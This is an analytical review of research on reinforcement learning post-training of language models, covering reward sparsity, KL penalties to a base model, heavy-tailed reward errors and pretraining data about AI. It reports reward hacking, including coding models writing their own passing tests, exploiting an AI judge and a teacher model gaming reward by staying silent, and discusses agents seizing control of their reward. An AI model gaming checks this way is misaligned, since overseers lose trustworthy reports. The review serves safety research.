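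In their experiments, process rewards raised the probability of correct responses that had started near zero, while outcome rewards left it near zero. Both the barrier and the ability of process rewards to overcome it depend on the simplified setting. Most real tasks accept many responses, which makes α larger than the probability of any one string. But few tasks have a checker that can determine whether a half-written answer is correct so far.

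### Coverage can collapse during training

A model that starts with good coverage can also lose it. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on.

Suppose a model gives the best response 17% of the time, a slightly worse one 70% and a bad one 13%, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.8. If training adjusts each response's score directly, one step changes the score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 0.034 for the best response and 0.07 for the second best, whose score rises more because the model produces it more often. The average reward goes up, but the best response becomes slightly less likely.

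The loss in this example is small and soon reverses, but Huang and colleagues construct tasks where it is severe. The base model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet before training gets within ε of the highest possible reward, the probability of that response falls to roughly $\exp(-c/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, where $c$ is a constant. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. The proof uses exact gradients, so unlucky sampling does not cause the loss. Best-of-n would solve the same tasks with a handful of samples.

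The tilted distribution gives the highest-reward response at least as much probability as the reference model does, so the loss of coverage comes from the path that training takes. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this loss. The penalty's coefficient, β, has to be very small for the model to come within ε of the best reward, and such a weak penalty counteracts the loss only after most of the coverage has gone.

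Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but repeatedly reset the reference to the current model. Each round then has a closer target, which is easier to reach. If every round reached its target exactly, the reward terms would add up from round to round, as they do for GRPO variants that measure the penalty from the current model. Huang and colleagues prove that ending each round sufficiently close to its target is enough to ensure that every intermediate model gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did, on most prompts. For a version of PPO with resets, in a model with fixed features, the number of steps grows only as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

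Resets preserve coverage but don't create it. The bound on the number of samples is still proportional to the average number of attempts the base model needs to succeed, so a one-in-a-million behaviour still takes very many samples to train. The resets also let the model move further from the base model with each round. DeepSeek and the developers of a recipe called ProRL already reset the reference, which gives the theory some support. However, the theorem shows that collapse happens in the worst case, and it may be milder in ordinary training.

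### Experiments with sparse and dense rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly tested the role of the starting rate in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Their first task was to produce the line from *Forrest Gump* about a box of chocolates. They made two altered versions of each of four Qwen models. They trained one version on film quotations, 20% of which were the target line. For the other, they reversed the training objective to suppress the target.

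The *sparse* reward paid out only if a response contained the complete quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The *dense* reward also gave credit for near misses, according to how many single-character edits separated the response from the target. Clay and colleagues measured the rates from 10,000 samples:

| Model | Unmodified, before | After sparse reward | After dense reward | With examples, before | After sparse reward |
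| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.8% | 100% |

All four suppressed versions started at 0% and stayed there under both rewards. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly.

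These results give a rough check of whether training reached the optimum, where the same reward and β would add about the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting rate. Under the sparse reward, Qwen2-1.5B gained 5.0 in log-odds when it started at 7.96% but only 0.8 when it started at 0.31%. Qwen3-1.7B gained 6.1 from 14.04% and 3.1 from 0.48%. The runs that started low therefore stopped well short of the optimum, as expected if successes were rare during training.

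The second task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$, and the answer is 117. Clay and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had post-training. For the dense reward, another language model checked for five steps of the solution and gave more credit for later ones, up to a total of 0.6. A correct answer earned 1. They measured success from 128 samples:

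| Version | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to suppress the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the dense reward, the unmodified model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one Clay and colleagues had used to train the first version. They conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support in the base model".

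The results support a weaker claim. Dense rewards worked well when the starting success rate was 3.92% and helped when it was 0.48%, but those rates are low rather than vanishingly small. At 3.92%, a group of eight attempts has a 27% chance of containing at least one correct answer. Where the measured starting rate was zero, it stayed at zero even with the dense reward.

The suppressed mathematics model is the most informative case. Its average reward rose to about 0.6 under the dense reward, yet none of its answers were correct. Completing all five steps earns 0.6, but so does the answer 118, which comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice and for which Clay and colleagues set a fixed reward. The model seems to have learned most of the solution, or at least this wrong answer. Clay and colleagues reasonably see this as evidence that dense reward can rebuild intermediate steps, but the behaviour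 they wanted never appeared.

Training against an answer may make it far less likely than if the model had never learned it, so suppression could be an unfair test. That can't explain the result for Qwen3-8B, whose unmodified version also stayed at 0% on the quotation. The reward may better explain that result. A sentence can share many letters with the target without being a step towards it, whereas the process reward in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem confirms each correct token in order. The experiments therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they show that partial credit isn't enough by itself.

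### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$.

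Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 problems from a school-level benchmark, they found at least one sound solution. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. The researchers conclude that current methods stay within what the base model can already do, while distillation from a stronger model can go beyond it.

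*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the most thorough recent evidence for this view. It compares 20 released models with their starting points and separates three sources of improvement: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, the third source never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed this for only five. The starting models solved many of the others when given more attempts.

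A smaller experiment had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems are weak evidence about rare behaviour. Yang's starting models had already learned long reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so the training may have had less to add than it would with a raw base model.

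Chen, Zheng and colleagues, however, argue that a fall in pass@k can hide new abilities. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances of solving other problems. They tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary training, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

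They also trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their reward for a wrong answer was −1, so training could push the model away from its mistakes even without a success. This helps a rare correct answer only so much. If mistakes that make up 90% of the distribution disappear and everything else keeps its proportions, the correct answer becomes ten times as likely.

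It is uncertain how much their method adds. Their full training method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks of hard problems, pass@256 changed by 0.2 points or less. Failing 256 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

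The same doubt applies more strongly to *KARL* (2026), which trained a search agent from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. This is a large practical gain outside mathematics, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original models often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up.

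Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by separating the ability to perform individual steps from the ability to produce a whole solution. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked combinations before reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions:

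| Model and preparation | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, separate operations only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, separate operations only | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |

All these models could perform both operations almost perfectly, but Qwen3-1.7B also needed a hundred examples of combining them before training worked. Gemma can seem like an exception because it had solved none of the test problems before training. However, according to its training logs, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Training could build on those few successes, and what the model learned carried over to problems it had never solved.

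This makes the dispute partly a matter of definition. A standard language model gives every string some probability, so strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can never add a response. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats elicitation and creation as ends of a range, with the amplification of rare but reachable behaviour in between. Whether training encounters any successes matters more in practice. Qu's results suggest that even a few successes can make previously inaccessible solutions common, but that without any, mastery of the separate steps may not help.

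### Honesty and accepting correction

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics, physics or fixed strings, where a program can check for success. Some of it could apply to behaviours such as admitting a mistake or accepting correction, but only if the conditions assumed in those experiments also hold for these behaviours.

The reward has to identify the behaviour reliably, which becomes harder as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose one response in 10,000 honestly admits a mistake, and a grader approves every such response but also 1% of the others. About 1% of all responses would then be rewarded, but about 99% of those would be approved in error, so training would mostly reinforce the wrong behaviour.

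The training prompts also need to give the behaviour a chance to occur. A model can't admit a mistake it hasn't made, or knowingly conceal one it can't detect. If few prompts create the necessary situation, a useful example will take much longer to appear than the behaviour's rate in that situation suggests.

Honesty may be easier for training to find than a fixed quotation in one respect. People can admit a mistake in many ways, so the total probability of an honest response may be far higher than that of any one wording. Partial credit is riskier for honesty, though, because a vague hedge could play the same role as the answer 118.

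The dispute over pass@k also matters less here. A model that admits its mistakes once in 256 conversations is not honest in any useful sense, so developers need a high rate of honest responses on the first attempt. Both sides agree that reinforcement learning can achieve this when the model can already produce the behaviour. It can do the same for unwanted behaviour that a faulty reward favours. If honest responses are too rare to find, demonstrations could supply the first successes, as they did for Qu's models. A hundred examples were enough to start learning on a puzzle with two operations, but this is weak evidence of how many a model would need before it admitted mistakes in situations unlike those in the examples.

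## Using the base model as a safety limit

The base model's influence makes a wanted behaviour harder to train if the base model rarely produces it, but developers also rely on that influence to keep unwanted behaviour rare. A base model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so a fine-tuned model that stays close to it should seldom do what people would almost never write.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the usual case for the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model from exploiting the reward model's errors. The title of a 2024 paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, sums up the broader hope that staying close to a trusted policy prevents bad behaviour even when the reward is wrong.

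How much protection this gives depends on how developers apply it. Suppose a behaviour has a reference rate of one in a trillion. The behaviour can reach about 0.5% if the fine-tuned model may move at most 0.1 nats from the reference, and 39% if the model may move 10 nats. A fixed β can be much stricter, because the tilted distribution raises log-odds by at most the range of rewards divided by β. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the same behaviour stays below one in 45 million.

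That last figure could be wrong if a response can earn an enormous reward, or if one in a trillion is an inaccurate estimate of how often trusted people would behave this way.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a response's score $U$ as its true value $V$ plus an error $X$. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential:

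$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0.$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some model has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\varepsilon$. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true value is light-tailed, any gain in average true value must shrink to zero along with the divergence, even if the average score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

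One can construct such a model by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the share of responses that score above it to $c/t$. These responses add roughly $c$ or more to the average. The KL divergence from the base model is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/P(U>t))$. In a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ rises.

For example, suppose the reward model overrates a worthless response by a million points, and the reference model gives that response once in a billion samples. Raising its rate to one in a thousand costs

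$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-9}} + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}$$

and adds 1,000 points to the average score. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.0013 points. The other 99.9% of responses haven't changed, so the model is about as useful as before, and "catastrophic" describes the failure of the optimisation more than the harm done. The harm could still be serious if the overrated response is dangerous. If the score had followed a bell curve instead, a change of 0.013 nats could have raised its average by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

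The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not produce one. With a fixed β, the optimal model in this example gives the worthless response almost every time, because doing so raises the score by nearly a million points and the penalty by only 2.1. Kwa and colleagues think that in general the score and the divergence will probably both grow, which may allow true value to grow too. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Once the average score is large, a model under a cap gains more by making its overrated responses more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

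Light tails are safer only if error and true value are independent. In that case, if both are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate independence. In their example of what can then go wrong, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the very highest scores go to mediocre responses with large errors.

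### What researchers have found in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

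Random samples rarely include responses from the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. This is a very small gain for that much divergence, unlike in the example of the million-point error. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and 30,000 samples have only a 0.003% chance of containing a one-in-a-billion response.

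Later work mostly agrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-n sampling, which depends on the very top of the score distribution, in 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 responses per prompt. The highest-scoring responses were worse than average only in rare cases, all in code generation. They also prove that no set of samples can show what happens in a part of the tail too small for those samples to reach.

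Estimates of how heavy a tail is can mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured toxicity scores, which raise the same statistical problem as reward scores. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier when tested with 2,000 prompts, raising its index by 0.28, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The tails also looked heavy only because the scores were capped at 1, and they looked light after a correction for the cap. It is therefore reasonable to think, from the evidence so far, that reward models have light-tailed scores, though nobody has measured errors as rare as one in a billion.

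### What a Bayesian predictor can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues question the base model instead. They assume that total reward lies between 0 and 1, so their argument doesn't depend on enormous rewards. But they also assume that getting close to the maximum is dangerous, for instance because a very capable agent could do so by taking control of whatever determines its reward.

Their idealised base model is a Bayesian predictor of how trusted people act. It gives every computer program that could describe those people's behaviour a prior weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits, and updates the weights using their observed actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

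Any program that describes the people well can be modified to follow the original until some event $E$ first happens and to pursue maximum reward from then on. The extra instructions must specify the event, the reward and the search for a good strategy. If they take $\Delta$ bits, the modified program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of data about the trusted people can separate them. When $E$ happens, the predictor must therefore give at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight to programs that pursue maximum reward.

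A fine-tuned model can exploit that share by copying the base model until $E$, which adds no divergence, and then switching to pursuing reward. Its total divergence from the base model is at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ nats, however long it pursues reward. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the total is at most 21 nats. Over 100,000 tokens, that averages 0.0002 nats per token, which would look like almost no change.

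The trusted people might never do anything of the kind. The predictor still gives it some probability because the training data doesn't show them in that situation, and the predictor has to give simple possibilities more weight than complicated ones. More training data helps very little. Some simple events are no longer unprecedented once they appear in the data, but other simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

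Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining keeps the divergence *from the trusted people to the base model* small, and the penalty keeps the divergence *from the fine-tuned model to the base model* small. Even when both are small, the fine-tuned model can be far from the people. Suppose people never do something and the base model does it once in a thousand times. The divergence from the people to the base model is then only 0.001 nats. A fine-tuned model identical to the base model incurs no penalty, but the divergence from that model to the people is infinite.

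Real base models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors over all programs. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a failure of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They didn't directly measure how much probability a real network gives to "imitate people, then pursue reward", which is an empirical question.

### The silent teacher

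Cohen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning amplifies simple behaviour that a base model can't rule out. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a fine-tuned version wrote the teacher's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over an episode of 256 tokens. An ordinary penalty on KL divergence from the base model was hard to tune because it either became irrelevant once the teacher found a good strategy or stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built the network so that its divergence over the whole episode couldn't exceed a set budget.

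With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, so a long run of empty replies earned more total reward than a few pleasant ones. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which made room for more of them. The first few empty turns used much of the budget, but staying silent after that used very little. A budget of 10 nats allowed only a partial switch to silence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

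When the episode length doubled to 512 tokens with the same total budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. The divergence per token halved, so a developer watching only that figure would have thought the limit had become stricter.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make any behaviour certain if the base model shows it at least once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers fall persistently silent that often in real conversations, and conclude that the base model probably makes silence too likely. Their conclusion is plausible, but it's a guess about the training data. The experiment also doesn't test the most worrying step of the argument, that strategies for maximising reward are simple enough to use little of the budget. Silence is simple for other reasons and happened to score well. The sample was small too, with three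 runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. A Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses, so an action gets some probability if one plausible hypothesis assigns it any, even if the others assign it none. Their model would instead give each action the *lowest* probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns it.

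Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses describe how a trusted teacher responds:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer the student | 97% | 95% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Ask a question | 1% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Stay silent | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Switching to silence carries a penalty of 4.6 nats under the average probabilities and an infinite penalty under the minimum probabilities. The minimum probabilities add up to only 91%, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining 9% probability.

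If the plausible hypotheses include the true description of the trusted people, the minimum of their probabilities never exceeds the true probability. Any model within a given KL budget of this cautious reference is then within the same budget of the trusted people. The set of plausible hypotheses can be made wide enough to include the true description with any chosen probability below 100%, as long as that description had some prior weight. The need for help also declines over time.

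Nobody knows how to compute this for a large language model, so there are no experiments. A set wide enough to be safe may also forbid nearly everything, so the system would constantly ask for help. A model that does only what people would certainly consider doing also can't go far beyond them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only "decently-superhuman performance". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest a different role for cautious prediction. A separate system without goals of its own would estimate the harm an agent's proposed action could do, and could block the action.

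### Which remedies address which problem

Bounded rewards solve the problem of heavy tails. If no score can exceed 1, raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that the limit has to apply to each response's score. If only the average were limited, a model could bring it close to the maximum with almost no KL divergence. Bounds can also distort a reward that should be heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Bounds also don't remove the problem that Cohen and colleagues found, because their theorem and experiment both used bounded rewards.

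Early stopping can help with either problem if the developer has a reliable measure of quality. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed as training went on, so stopping near the peak would have avoided most of the damage. KL divergence is a poor signal for when to stop, because a large error can take effect at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Training may also never find the overrated response. In 1.2 million attempts, the chance of sampling a one-in-a-billion string is about 0.1%, whereas a behaviour with a rate of one in 22,000 would appear about 54 times. Early stopping does not help with a model that behaves normally until an unprecedented event, because its quality does not decline beforehand.

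Ensembles of reward models can expose an error that only some members share. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious score, $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average is over plausible rewards. Suppose nine of ten equally credible reward models give a response 0 and the tenth gives it a million. The ordinary average is 100,000, but the cautious score at β = 0.1 is 0.01. The cautious score doesn't help if all ten models make the same mistake. Developers would need an ensemble of *base models* to address the weakness in the base model, and such an ensemble could approximate the cautious reference. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

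Other penalties could replace KL divergence. Total variation distance would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on it, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base model imitates people perfectly. Zhang and colleagues recommend *Rényi divergence*, which with an order $\alpha$ above 1 penalises large increases in probability more heavily:

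$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y \pi(y)^\alpha\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

They prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores. The costs of three changes show where it helps:

| Change in a behaviour's rate | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 6.9 |
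| 1 in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 in 22,000 to 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The Rényi penalty is large for the small, high-reward change, but for a complete switch to silence it is no larger than the KL penalty. The argument about Bayesian predictors also still applies, because its proof limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and the same limit applies to Rényi divergence of every order.

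Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger reward model's scores collapsed. Higher Rényi orders reduced that mismatch. This supports the theory, although the heavy tails were artificial and both scores came from reward models.

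### How well the penalty works in practice

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, is common even though the measured tails of reward distributions look light. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimising a model for an imperfect reward eventually lowers quality as the model moves away from its starting point. Two proposed explanations for reward hacking could both be true. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors in the reward that depend on an output's true value. Cohen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning finds simple behaviours that base models make too likely.

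Recent experiments with the KL penalty have had mixed results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model learned to exploit the language model that judged it, to a similar extent at every penalty weight β from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger penalty can stop this kind of hacking by preventing the model from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), coding models could cheat by writing their own passing tests. When trained without a penalty, they did this in 49.8% of responses under one prompt. Increasing the KL penalty suppressed the cheating but left accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method, PPR, suppressed the cheating and kept the gains from training.

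The penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. In a controlled experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of cheating among accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of good and bad answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty.

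Some developers now penalise distance from a newer reference model instead of the original base model. *ARMOR* uses the current best model as the reference, because penalising distance from the original base model quickly made performance worse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference works better than keeping the original one and gradually weakening the penalty. These changes may well improve the model, but they weaken the argument from human-like text, because the new reference is a product of reward training.

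### Checking the tail probabilities

With bounded rewards, the KL penalty limits how far fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but how strict that limit is depends on the probabilities the base model gives to things it almost never does. Suppose a base model imitates trusted people who would fall silent in one conversation in a billion, but it puts the rate at one in 22,000. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, fine-tuning could raise the rate of silence to 50%, compared with at most about 0.002% if the base model were accurate. Yet the error adds only 0.00005 nats per conversation to the base model's loss on held-out text, which is too little to detect in an ordinary evaluation.

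A reference model can also make the opposite error and be too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted reference models to expert demonstrations of robot control. Away from the demonstrations, the models became almost certain about actions that the data did not support. The KL penalty became extremely large there and held the learner to bad actions, which made training slow and unstable. Their remedy was a reference model that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations. This gives the learner room to improve, but it also loosens the limit most in the situations where Cohen and colleagues want it tightest.

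Even when a developer computes the probability that a base model assigns to a dangerous response, it is hard to say what that probability should be. There are records of what people did in common situations but not in unprecedented ones, so in an unprecedented situation even a very low probability can't be checked against how trusted people would behave.

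## Experiments that change only the base model

The formula for the tilted distribution predicts how a difference between two reference models carries over into the fine-tuned ones, but only at the optimum and only if both get the same rewards. To find out what happens in practice, researchers take models that differ before post-training and give them all the same post-training. The best-controlled way is to pretrain several models from scratch, changing only one thing in the data. Tice and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, which cost about $35,000 each. Other groups compare existing families, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which differ in their data, architecture, size and much else.

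### Pretraining text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on accounts of AI misbehaviour, from science fiction to safety research, makes a model more likely to misbehave. They pretrained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the data. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. All four models then had the same post-training, adapted from Olmo 3, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs.

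The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it preserve the current system's values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues drew the other 1,503 questions from a textbook and wrote no documents for them.

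The table shows the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. In the tests after post-training, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant or, in the last column, as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Before, matched questions | Before, held-out questions | After, matched | After, held-out | After, matched, "harmless" prompt |
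| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% | 9% |

Aligned documents had by far the largest effect before post-training, and the effect was about as large on the held-out questions as on the matched ones. Most of it remained after post-training. With the "harmless" prompt, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the aligned-document model 9%. Some of the unfiltered model's drop from 45% to 34% came from the prompt rather than post-training, since its rate fell only to 41% with the plainer prompt.

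The gap between these two models, in log-odds, was 2.1 before post-training and 1.6 after it, with the plainer prompt. Training with a KL penalty would preserve the whole gap at the optimum, and training on unlimited supervised examples would remove it. The actual post-training preserved about three quarters of it.

That might be because this post-training had little bearing on the behaviour tested. As Tice and colleagues point out, its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar risks. When post-training provides little evidence about how to act in a situation, what the model learned in pretraining should have more influence. Other training can also produce low rates of misalignment. With the "harmless" prompt, two ordinary models of about the same size, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 2 7B, chose the misaligned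 action 8% and 19% of the time without training on any of the synthetic documents. These models differ from the experimental ones in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

The effect may also be fairly narrow. Each matched question had about 2,800 synthetic documents about its scenario, and the held-out questions had the same format and came from the same question-writing model. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about admirable AI characters, mostly in lower-stakes settings, but this worked much less well. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on personality tests.

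### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues found that they did not need to change the whole of pretraining. They trained further versions with only 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, about a tenth as many as before. They added these either during midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training, or in an extra billion tokens of training at the end.

| Synthetic documents | When added | Before post-training | After, "harmless" prompt |
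| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | At the very end | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | At the very end | 74% | 43% |

Documents added late changed the base model more than documents spread throughout pretraining, but post-training also undid more of that change. After post-training, the model given aligned documents at the very end did as well as the one given them throughout. A developer could therefore try adding such documents to an existing base model without pretraining it again.

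Tice and colleagues describe the loss of capability as minimal. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when they added aligned documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them late. Some individual scores fell further. With documents throughout, the score on an easy science test fell from 85% to 74%. The score on PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical tasks, fell from 66% to 55%, not far above guessing. They trained each model only once, so it's hard to tell how much of this comes from the documents and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

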